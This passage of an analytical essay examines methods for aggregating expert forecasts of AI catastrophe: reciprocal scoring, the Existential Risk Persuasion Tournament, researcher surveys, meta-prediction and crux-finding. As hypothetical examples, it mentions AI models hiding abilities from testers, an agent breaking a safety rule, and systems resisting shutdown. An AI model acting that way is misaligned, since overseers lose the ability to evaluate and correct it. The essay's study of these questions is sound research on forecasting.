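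One conscientious person is enough here only because the prize is all or nothing. In practice, Karger and colleagues pay forecasters according to how close they are to the other team's median. If 49 members of a team of 50 say 100 million, the median is 100 million whatever Anna says, and the other team does best by saying 100 million too. So the method works only if each forecaster believes that most of the other team is doing serious work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that good forecasters who know a panel is full of poor ones will predict the poor ones' answer. The method therefore relies on people with strong track records.

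The assumption that serious work leads everyone to the same answer is harder to defend for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years have arrived at probabilities below 0.1% and above 20%. A forecaster who expects such a split has to guess which camp the other group's median will fall in, and knowing more about AI may not help her guess.

Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams, or comparing each forecast with those of randomly chosen people on other teams. To discourage laziness, they would require visible contributions to the team's discussions and award prizes for good explanations.

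### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, oil and share prices, the weather and earthquakes, whose answers they could check at the end of the month. They recruited online workers and kept 1,284 of them after excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers.

The participants were randomly assigned to three groups. In the Brier group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

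Each participant gave five numbers per question, from a value she thought had a 5% chance of being too high to one she thought had a 95% chance. The main measure used only the middle number. The table shows errors on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so lower is better. (The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasts raised its mean.)

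| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, and both did clearly better than no scoring. One of the two methods may still be better than the other. Each group's score had a standard error of 0.05, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1, more than half of the improvement over the control group.

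The reciprocal group did slightly worse on the measure that used all five forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant. But that measure adds up the squared distance of each forecast from the outcome, so it penalizes wide ranges even when they are justified. A participant would have got her best expected score by entering her best guess five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain why the reciprocal group did worse.

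People in the reciprocal group weren't especially good at predicting the superforecasters. For new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June, their median forecast was about 122,000. The Brier group said 118,000, and the superforecasters said 75,000. People paid to predict the superforecasters seem to have done much the same thing as people paid to predict the outcome, as Karger and colleagues had hoped.

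Karger and colleagues did not test the hardest part of using this method on extinction. They told the reciprocal group that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, but the superforecasters were actually competing for the best Brier scores, which gave them a direct reason to predict the real outcomes. On a question about 2100, each group could only try to match the other. The study shows that people still make an effort when they believe both groups are scored this way, but it doesn't show that such scoring would produce accurate forecasts.

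### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues' second study did use a closed loop. In August 2020, they recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters who had done well in earlier tournaments. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 hypothetical measures, including two packages of several policies. They did the same for 2021 with a smaller set of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between her estimate and the other team's median.

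The two teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected the largest effect from a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with a median estimate of 48,000 deaths prevented in 2020. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent almost no deaths that year.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams drew on the same published models, clinical studies and news. Astral Codex Ten argues that even matching the best scientific paper on the subject wouldn't have been very impressive, since the forecasters could have found that paper and copied its results.

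Later research partly supports the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European regions that found limits on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones.

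The forecasts of deaths without new policies are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September, 317,000 people had died that year. The policy ranking could still be right, because it depends on differences between forecasts. But anyone who matched the other team's low figures would have earned a good reciprocal score.

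### The pull of what everyone knows

The main theoretical objection to reciprocal scoring is that forecasters rewarded for matching others will give too much weight to shared information. Economists know this effect from Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's work on people who want both to be right and to act like everyone else.

The earlier example of an AI agent that breaks a safety rule shows how this happens. The true rate is 18%, but each honest expert gives equal weight to her own test runs and to a shared report that puts the rate at 6%, so their answers average 12%.

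Suppose half of each expert's reward depends on being right and half on matching her colleagues' average. The first half represents how much she cares about the truth, since nobody can pay her for being right about a question that can't be resolved. She does best by reporting a number halfway between her own best estimate of the rate and the average she expects from her colleagues.

Let k be the weight that every expert gives to her own runs. Her best estimate of the true rate gives them a weight of 1/2. She expects her colleagues' runs to average that best estimate, so her own runs affect her prediction of their average answer with a weight of only k/2. Combining the two halves gives

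k = ½ × ½ + ½ × k/2,

so k is 1/3. The experts' own runs now count for a third instead of a half, and the report counts for two-thirds. If a share r of the reward is for matching, the same reasoning gives k = (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| Share of the reward for matching | Weight on an expert's own runs | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 12% |
| Half | 1/3 | 10% |
| Nine-tenths | 1/11 | 7.1% |
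| All | 0 | 6% |

Two separate panels that had read the same report would agree closely with each other, and the organisers might take this as a sign of accuracy. If forecasters were rewarded only for matching one another, none would have a reason to do her own runs.

This problem does not arise in Karger and colleagues' formal model because the model has no shared report. Each forecaster cares about the truth and about matching the others, and her only evidence is a private signal. That signal is her best guess of both the truth and the others' average, so she reports it. Karger and colleagues conclude that larger prizes will bring more effort and better forecasts. If forecasters shared a report, a larger prize for matching would also make them rely more on that report.

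Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen as a precedent for their method. In the model, two people earn more the closer their answers are. In equilibrium, their answers reveal their common knowledge, meaning what both know and know that the other knows. But the model also supports the objection, since an expert's private test results aren't common knowledge.

### How good are the replies?

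Karger and colleagues accept that a forecaster who has read an untranslated article would have reason to ignore it if she thought the other team hadn't seen it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. She should then expect the other team to know about the article, so she should include it in her own forecast.

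This works for information that anyone could find with enough searching. If each person's chance of finding the article were 1% instead of 10%, the team would miss it about 60% of the time. Anyone who did find it would also have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. But an employee of an AI company who has seen an unpublished safety test can be almost certain that the other team hasn't seen it.

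Astral Codex Ten suggests that ignoring such secrets may amount to a ban on insider trading, "which is supposed to be good." That may be an acceptable tradeoff in a contest, but organisers of an AI risk panel invite company researchers largely because those researchers know things that outsiders don't.

After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven said their reports typically differed from their beliefs by 15%. Asked about reasons for departing from their beliefs, three participants said they might have had information the other team lacked, and seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. So some forecasters did distort their reports, but the effect seems to have been modest in this group.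 Most of what they knew was public, so a panel with more private information could show a larger effect.

Forecasters might also adjust their answers because they think the other group is biased. Karger and colleagues reply that this makes little sense when the other group has an excellent record. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to rare, extreme events. The tournaments that identified superforecasters deliberately used questions about outcomes that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. A forecaster could reasonably trust the other group on elections and still expect it to be wrong about extinction, and reciprocal scoring would then reward her for repeating the group's mistake.

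Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make a more cautious case for the method. They call reciprocal scores a "silver-standard" measure, below the gold standard of comparing forecasts with outcomes. They would trust these scores only if using them reduces noise or bias, or helps predict things that researchers can check. The benefit is that forecasters get feedback within days on questions about events 25 years away. The paper also proposes asking each forecaster two questions about each distant event, one about her own answer and one about the other team's median. This weakens the objection about shared information, because she can earn the reward by predicting the median without changing her own answer.

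### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main use of reciprocal scoring on AI risk so far has been the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

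Over the tournament's four stages, participants worked in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only after a stage of teamwork. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most of the prize money was for tasks such as persuading others, forecasting intermediate events and guessing what other participants would say, rather than for predicting extinction.

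Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that reciprocal scoring applied to questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended only on these predictions, so a participant could put extinction at 20%, predict that superforecasters would say 0.5%, and still get a high score. The score gave her no reason to move her own forecast towards the consensus, but it also gave her no direct reason to make that forecast accurate.

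The table gives the median forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Extinction" included any outcome in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The "best predictors" are the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores.

| | All superforecasters | Best predictors among superforecasters | All AI experts | Best predictors among AI experts |
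|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Figures of 6% and 1% also circulate, but these are the two groups' estimates of extinction from any cause. (In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives them correctly at first and later quotes them as the AI figures.)

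Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, compared with 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction without that assumption. The experts' estimate was still six times as high. The teams' written reasons show that participants also disagreed about whether an AI system could kill everyone. Some stressed how hard it would be to reach millions of people in remote places, while others argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

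The two groups disagreed less about priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%).

### Who predicted whom?

Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts. Hadshar reports that the entire difference came from their being better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may simply have known one another's views.

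Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar suggests that if people who predict others well are also more accurate in general, this is a reason to give the lower estimates more weight. She mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they also do for forecasts about 2100. When the institute later scored the tournament, it found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risk.

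A simpler explanation for the pattern would be that everyone assumes others share their own view. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% would then predict the superforecasters' 0.38% almost perfectly. Someone who says one in a million would miss by only 0.38 percentage points, while someone who says 20% would miss by nearly 20. If the scoring uses distances in percentage points, the less worried participants will do better even if they know no more about AI than the others. The top fifth of the AI experts also consisted of only five people, so I wouldn't read much into their 0.24%.

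The people most worried about AI do seem to have made this kind of error. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This error can also affect the minimal pivot, which corrects the average forecast by subtracting the mean meta-prediction. If worried people overestimate how worried everyone else is, the pivot will lower the risk estimate for a reason unrelated to private evidence.

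### Four months of argument

Hardly anyone changed sides, despite the prizes for persuasion. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the convergence as minimal. The later article agrees, and says this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners. Karger and colleagues find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts wouldn't be tested soon enough to embarrass them. They note in support that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

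That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the proponents were right, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Some participants said afterwards that they were tired by the time the two groups met, and that written comment threads were a poor way to work through complicated disagreements. The reciprocal score didn't encourage people to change their minds either, because a superforecaster who learned why the experts were worried could predict their answers better, and earn the reward, without changing her own forecast. But fatigue and format probably don't fully explain why the groups converged so little, because a smaller follow-up project in which people spent 50 to 100 hours on the question also produced very little convergence.

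## Do AI experts meet the assumptions that meta-prediction needs?

Participants in the persuasion tournament argued for four months and barely changed their minds. If they had started from a common prior and shared their evidence, their estimates should have ended up much closer together. The table lists the assumptions that matter most for AI risk and the methods that need them.

| Assumption | Methods that need it |
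|---|---|
| Respondents know how views and evidence are spread among their colleagues | Surprisingly popular answer, pivoting, population-mean-based aggregation |
| Respondents share a common prior | The same three, and the Bayesian truth serum |
| Their signals are conditionally independent | The same three, and the Bayesian truth serum |
| Somebody on the panel holds the decisive evidence, or the panel does as a whole | Surprisingly popular answer, population-mean-based aggregation |
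| Everyone reads the question the same way | All of them, including reciprocal scoring |

### Do AI researchers know what their colleagues think?

The largest test comes from natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then chose one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) to predict what share of active NLP researchers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

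| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

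Respondents predicted their peers' views more accurately on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where they expected a fairly even split. The survey found that 58% agreed AGI should be a significant priority for the field and 57% agreed recent work was a significant step towards it. A smaller share, 36%, thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

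These opinions are now dated, but the size of the errors is still informative. People who attended the same conferences misjudged opinion in their field by up to 30 percentage points. Keeping only the confident predictions wouldn't have helped, because respondents who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

Part of the error may come from the survey format. Respondents predicted a view's popularity by choosing a percentage band, and Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint, so someone who correctly chose 0–20% was recorded as predicting 10%. If only 3% of researchers held that view, it would look less popular than predicted even though nobody had made a mistake. Respondents who had no idea how common a view was may also have guessed close to 50%.

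The makeup of the sample explains some of the remaining prediction errors. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were academics, who were much more likely than industry researchers to say that private firms had too much influence (82% versus 58%). A respondent could therefore have judged the field's views correctly but still mispredicted the survey result. But the sample's makeup doesn't explain the result on neighbouring sciences, because even among industry researchers 68% agreed, well above the predicted 53%.

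Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have also misjudged one another. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them, recruited almost entirely through posts on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Each person rated statements of the form "I think X", and later rated "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X".

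Most of the researchers surveyed didn't expect AGI within five years, but predicted that the community did. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see alignment and AI capabilities work as incompatible, and overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community valued high intelligence. But they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, possibly because researchers publish on the directions they believe in, while many keep their AGI forecasts to themselves.

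In February and March 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 people for the probability that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. It also asked them to predict the median answer in their own expert group. The accuracy of this prediction affected their pay, so they had an incentive to predict carefully.

| Expert group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
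|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI group's 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. Participants may have thought they had special information, or that other people were generally too cautious. Professional pressure may have kept people who expected early dates from saying so. Or the survey may have attracted such people, and participants didn't allow for that. Only special information would justify moving the group's answer further from its prediction.

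The numbers themselves suggest that something else is going on. Under the model behind pivoting, the AI group's gap implies that the right probability is above 50%, while the forecasters' gap implies that it is below 15%. Both can't be right. (Pivoting uses means, not medians, and seven forecasters are very few, so chance could be responsible for their gap.)

AI Impacts tried something similar much earlier, as a game. *Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016) invited readers of the AI Impacts blog to guess the median answers of about 1,600 authors from two machine learning conferences. The players didn't have to be AI researchers, so the game couldn't show how well researchers know each other's views. Grace wanted to know whether people who think about the future of AI misjudge AI researchers as badly as philosophers had misjudged one another. In an earlier study, philosophers had got their profession's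 leading view wrong on four of thirty questions.

People still disagree about what the alignment community believes. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) started the polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* because the people they had talked to had very different intuitions about this. For *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, they added a panel of 15 alignment researchers and plan to compare the panel's answers with everyone else's.

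### A gap that says nothing about the risk

To see the effect such ignorance can have, suppose a hundred experts have all read the same reports about AI and none has private evidence. Thirty of them put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Most of these thirty work at a few safety groups, so the other seventy rarely meet them.

Each expert guesses from the people she knows. The concerned experts predict that 34% of the panel will say "above 10%", and the unconcerned ones predict 14%. The average prediction is

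0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

The surprisingly popular method selects "above 10%" because that answer's actual share, 30%, is higher than its predicted share, 20%. But this gap arises only because the unconcerned majority knows few concerned people. If the organisers published the result and repeated the survey, everyone could predict 30% and the gap would disappear, even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

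Visibility can also push the result the other way. If the thirty concerned experts gave so many interviews that their colleagues predicted 40%, the method would select "not above 10%" on the same evidence. Something similar may have happened in the NLP survey, where Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion made the view about scaling seem more common than it was.

### A common prior

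The example doesn't explain why experts who have read the same reports disagree, but different priors are enough to cause such disagreement. One researcher may start from the fact that no technology has ever ended civilisation, and another from the thought that people have never built anything more intelligent than themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that in work on catastrophic AI risk, people dispute both how a disaster could unfold and the values of the key parameters.

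The surprisingly popular method can still work when experts have different priors, if everyone knows how many colleagues hold each prior. Each expert could then work out what share of the panel would say "above 10%" if the danger were real and what share would if it weren't. Each prediction would fall between those two shares, so in a large panel the gap between the actual and predicted shares would still indicate the right answer. The method can fail when experts don't know their colleagues' priors and assume they match their own.

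Suppose that 14 of the hundred experts are publicly concerned, 66 are publicly sceptical, and 20 have never said what they think. Each expert assumes that the quiet ones share her view, so a sceptical expert predicts that 14% will say "above 10%" and a concerned expert predicts 34%. If 16 of the quiet experts turn out to be concerned, 30% of the panel will say "above 10%" and the average prediction will be 20%, as before.

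If all the quiet experts were unconcerned instead, 14% would say "above 10%" and the average prediction would be

0.14 × 34% + 0.86 × 14% = 16.8%,

so the method would select "not above 10%". The evidence about AI is identical in the two cases. The method's answer depends on what the quiet colleagues already believed.

Some people may be reluctant to share their real views on AI risk. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalls feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, for fear of making themselves or the community look a bit weird. That person answered honestly anyway, but others may say nothing, at least in public.

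McCoy and Prelec's single-question model assumes that respondents differ only in the signals they receive, so it can't represent separate camps with different priors. Organisers can't easily check for such camps by asking experts for their priors, because experts have already seen a lot of evidence before anyone surveys them. Chen and colleagues treat the prior as an "as-if" assumption for much the same reason.

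### Conditional independence

AI experts get much of their information from the same places. In the NLP survey, 76% of respondents posted on Twitter or followed research there, and 37% had heard about the survey on it. Most participants in the digital minds survey reported some connection to communities such as effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether these communities attract people who already take digital minds seriously, amplify their views, or lead them to good arguments, and the members' agreement would be useful evidence only in the last case.

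The main danger is evidence that people don't realise they share. Suppose thirty experts have each heard in confidence about a failed safety test at an AI company. Each thinks that few others know, so the panel predicts that 20% of its members will answer "above 10%", but 30% do. The method then counts one test as thirty separate observations. If the test was faulty, all thirty experts make the same mistake, and recruiting more people who have heard about it won't help.

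Confidentiality makes this kind of overlap hard to notice, because people who have promised not to discuss a test can't find out that they all heard about the same one. Chen and colleagues point out that if everyone's information is perfectly correlated, the population effectively has only one opinion and there is nothing to combine. A panel drawn from a few connected organisations could be close to this extreme.

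### Does anyone on the panel have the decisive evidence?

When a question is about an existing model, some people probably have important information about the answer. For example, the staff who trained a model may know the most about whether it hides an ability from its testers. But only 22% of the NLP respondents worked in industry, and AI Impacts thinks its own survey probably under-represents staff at leading AI companies.

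Meta-prediction can also miss the right answer when only a few experts know it. Suppose two people on a panel of a hundred have seen conclusive evidence that the model is hiding something, and everyone else says it isn't. The method gives the right answer only if the panel predicts, on average, that less than 2% of its members will say the model is hiding something. People who write 5% when they mean "hardly anyone" would easily push the average above that, and the insiders would then do more good by telling the others what they saw.

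For questions about the distant future, the decisive evidence may not exist yet. For example, 61% of respondents to the NLP survey thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results of the past fifty years in linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents predicted a considerably lower percentage, so this was also the surprisingly popular answer. Michael and colleagues were surprised, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet that description.

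Language models have improved greatly since then, mostly without such help, so the answer now looks doubtful. If it is wrong, that doesn't count against the method, which can only bring out what respondents' evidence supports. But it would be a reason for caution in applying the method to questions about AI in 2050.

### Does everyone read the question alike?

To predict her colleagues' answers, an expert has to guess how they understand the question. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and asked people to use the definition they thought the community should use. Some respondents objected to the catastrophe question. A few would have agreed if it had described something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, and others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions at all.

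Respondents may interpret a term differently even when a survey defines it. Caviola and Saad defined AGI as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. One participant pointed out that this could mean a system able to do the tasks or one already doing them in the economy. Another had to decide what "almost all" meant, and settled on 99% of US jobs.

Michael and colleagues argue that vague wording should affect answers and predictions equally, so comparing the two is still meaningful. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether researchers know each other's views, but it isn't enough for finding the right answer. If some experts count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe and others count only deaths, the panel is answering two questions, and organisers can't use the same gap between answers and predictions to work out the answer to both.

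### How could organisers design a better survey?

**Collecting answers before any discussion** might keep the discussion from distorting predictions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers had groups of language-model agents simulate people discussing a policy that 80% of the group privately opposed. They then asked the opponents what share of the group was privately opposed. Agents based on three different models gave average estimates of 66%, 49% and 42%. Language models aren't AI experts, so this is only suggestive. Asking early also can't undo the effects of conversations that experts have been having for years.

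**Ask for predictions by subgroup.** This would help a lot in the example of the isolated safety groups. Suppose that 30 of the hundred experts work on safety. About 90% of these say "above 10%", compared with about 4% of the other seventy. An unconcerned expert may know both of these percentages and still predict only 14% overall, because she thinks that just 12% of the panel work on safety. If she gives the two percentages separately, the organisers can weight them by the panel's real composition:

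0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 4% ≈ 30%.

The gap disappears, as it should.

Some people already predict this way. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a survey answered by 44 people, about 38% of those invited. The organiser also let readers predict the results first. One reader, in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, assumed that a quarter of the respondents would come from MIRI, an institute known for its pessimism about AI. The reader expected this quarter to average 40% and everyone else 10%, which gives an overall mean of 17.5%. If such a prediction is wrong, anyone checking it can see whether the reader misjudged what MIRI staff believe or how many of them would reply.

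Organisers also have to say whether they want a prediction about the people who answer or about the whole field. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of effective altruists, who showed less enthusiasm for causes aimed at the long-term future than they had predicted. A critic attributed the gap to the choice of respondents. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the organisers replied that nearly all their respondents were highly engaged in the movement, but acknowledged that the predictions were closer to the results of a 2020 survey. The respondents may have missed a change in the movement, or they may have predicted the movement's views correctly but answered as part of an unrepresentative sample.

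Dividing experts into subgroups doesn't solve every problem with meta-prediction. Caviola and Saad asked people to predict only their own expert group's answers, and the AI researchers' predictions were still off by 18 points. Dividing a panel of 30 into five groups would also leave only about six people in each.

Organisers could ask each expert which evidence influenced them most and how many colleagues they think have seen it. They might find, for example, that thirty warnings are all based on one test. However, experts bound by confidentiality may be unable to answer, and few people can trace the sources of a belief they formed over ten years.

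Chen and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions about what experts think their peers would say if the danger were real, and what they would say if it weren't. Their reason is that many experiments have found that people struggle to reason through hypothetical cases one at a time.

Real private evidence can also produce the totals in the invented example, so it helps to compare the predictions of people who disagree. Suppose every expert starts at 10% and has a 30% chance of seeing a warning sign if the danger is real, or 18.8% if it isn't. If the danger is real, about 30% of a large panel will say "above 10%", and the panel's average prediction of that share will again be 20%.

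| | Private evidence and a common prior | Isolated colleagues or different priors |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "above 10%" | 30% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 20% | 20% |
| Prediction by the concerned | 20.5% | 34% |
| Prediction by the unconcerned | 19.8% | 14% |

With private evidence, the two sides make almost the same prediction, because someone who sees a weak warning sign learns little from it about what her colleagues have seen. In general, if respondents meet the assumptions, two people's predictions can't differ by more than their own probabilities do. If one person puts the danger at 20% and another puts it at 2%, their predictions can differ by at most 18 points, and a larger gap would mean that at least one assumption had failed.

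This check could raise many false alarms, since people rely heavily on their own views when they predict other people's. When students predicted what share of students would wear the "Repent" sign, those who would wear it gave a figure 31 percentage points higher than those who wouldn't. A panel with useful private evidence might fail the check for the same reason. Passing it wouldn't prove much either, because isolated experts could happen to make similar predictions.

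**Questions that resolve soon could test the method.** Caviola and Saad want future surveys to include short-term questions, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become politically prominent within two years. If organisers collected both experts' own answers and their meta-predictions on a few dozen such questions, they could see whether a correction is more accurate than the plain average for this panel. AE Studio's question about AGI within five years can be checked in spring 2029, if people can agree by then on what counts as AGI.

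Success on these questions would be encouraging but might not carry over to extinction. If the panel's actual and predicted answers differ on next year's benchmark scores, the gap could come from company staff who have seen unreleased models. A gap on extinction could instead come from people who have kept quiet about their fears.

Organisers could report the gap without using it as a correction, for example by publishing that 30% of experts put the risk above 10% and that the panel expected only 20% to do so. Readers would need to know who answered and how they understood the question, but not whether the experts shared a prior or had independent evidence. The result would also be useful to experts. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she wrongly thinks the field doesn't value it. Publishing the gap could correct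 that mistake, but the next survey's predictions would then partly reflect what respondents remembered from the last one.

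## What can be learned from experts who still disagree after discussion?

Publishing the gap between experts' answers and their predictions of each other's answers may show them they have misjudged each other, but it doesn't explain why one expert says 0.1% and another says 25%. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to combine such answers and instead ask what would change each expert's mind. They look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the two sides' probabilities, ideally ones that people can answer within a few years.

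Suppose two experts disagree about extinction risk only because one expects AI systems to resist being shut down and the other doesn't. Whether the systems resist is then a crux, and the experts will agree once they learn the answer. If they would still disagree after learning it, something else is causing their disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes in April and May 2023, after participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their views.

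The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers, who were expected to give a figure above 10%. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

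Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts in three sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
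|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Each median moved by about a fifth of its starting value, and the higher one was still more than 100 times the lower. The debate may not have caused all of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

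Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining gap. In a final survey, the concerned participants listed the sceptics' best arguments in much the same terms as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and theory without real examples deserves little weight. The sceptics summarised the other side about as well. (Someone can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding may take longer.)

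The medians were still 1% and 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the strict definition of catastrophe isn't the main reason for the disagreement either.

### How much is an answer worth?

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, almost all with a deadline of 2030. To rank the questions, they needed to measure how far each answer would move a person's estimate.

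Take an invented expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that, by 2030, testers will catch an AI model hiding a dangerous ability, and that this would raise her estimate to 38%. Her estimate for the other case then follows, because the two must average back to 20%:

0.25 × 38% + 0.75 × 14% = 9.5% + 10.5% = 20%.

If the testers catch nothing, she should lower her estimate to 14%. If she had said 90% instead of 38%, the first term alone would have been 22.5%, so no answer for the second case could have brought the average back down to 20%.

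The value of information is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The institute measures a move from an estimate q to an estimate p with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A move from 20% to 38% gives 0.086, and a move from 20% to 14% gives 0.012. The value of the question is

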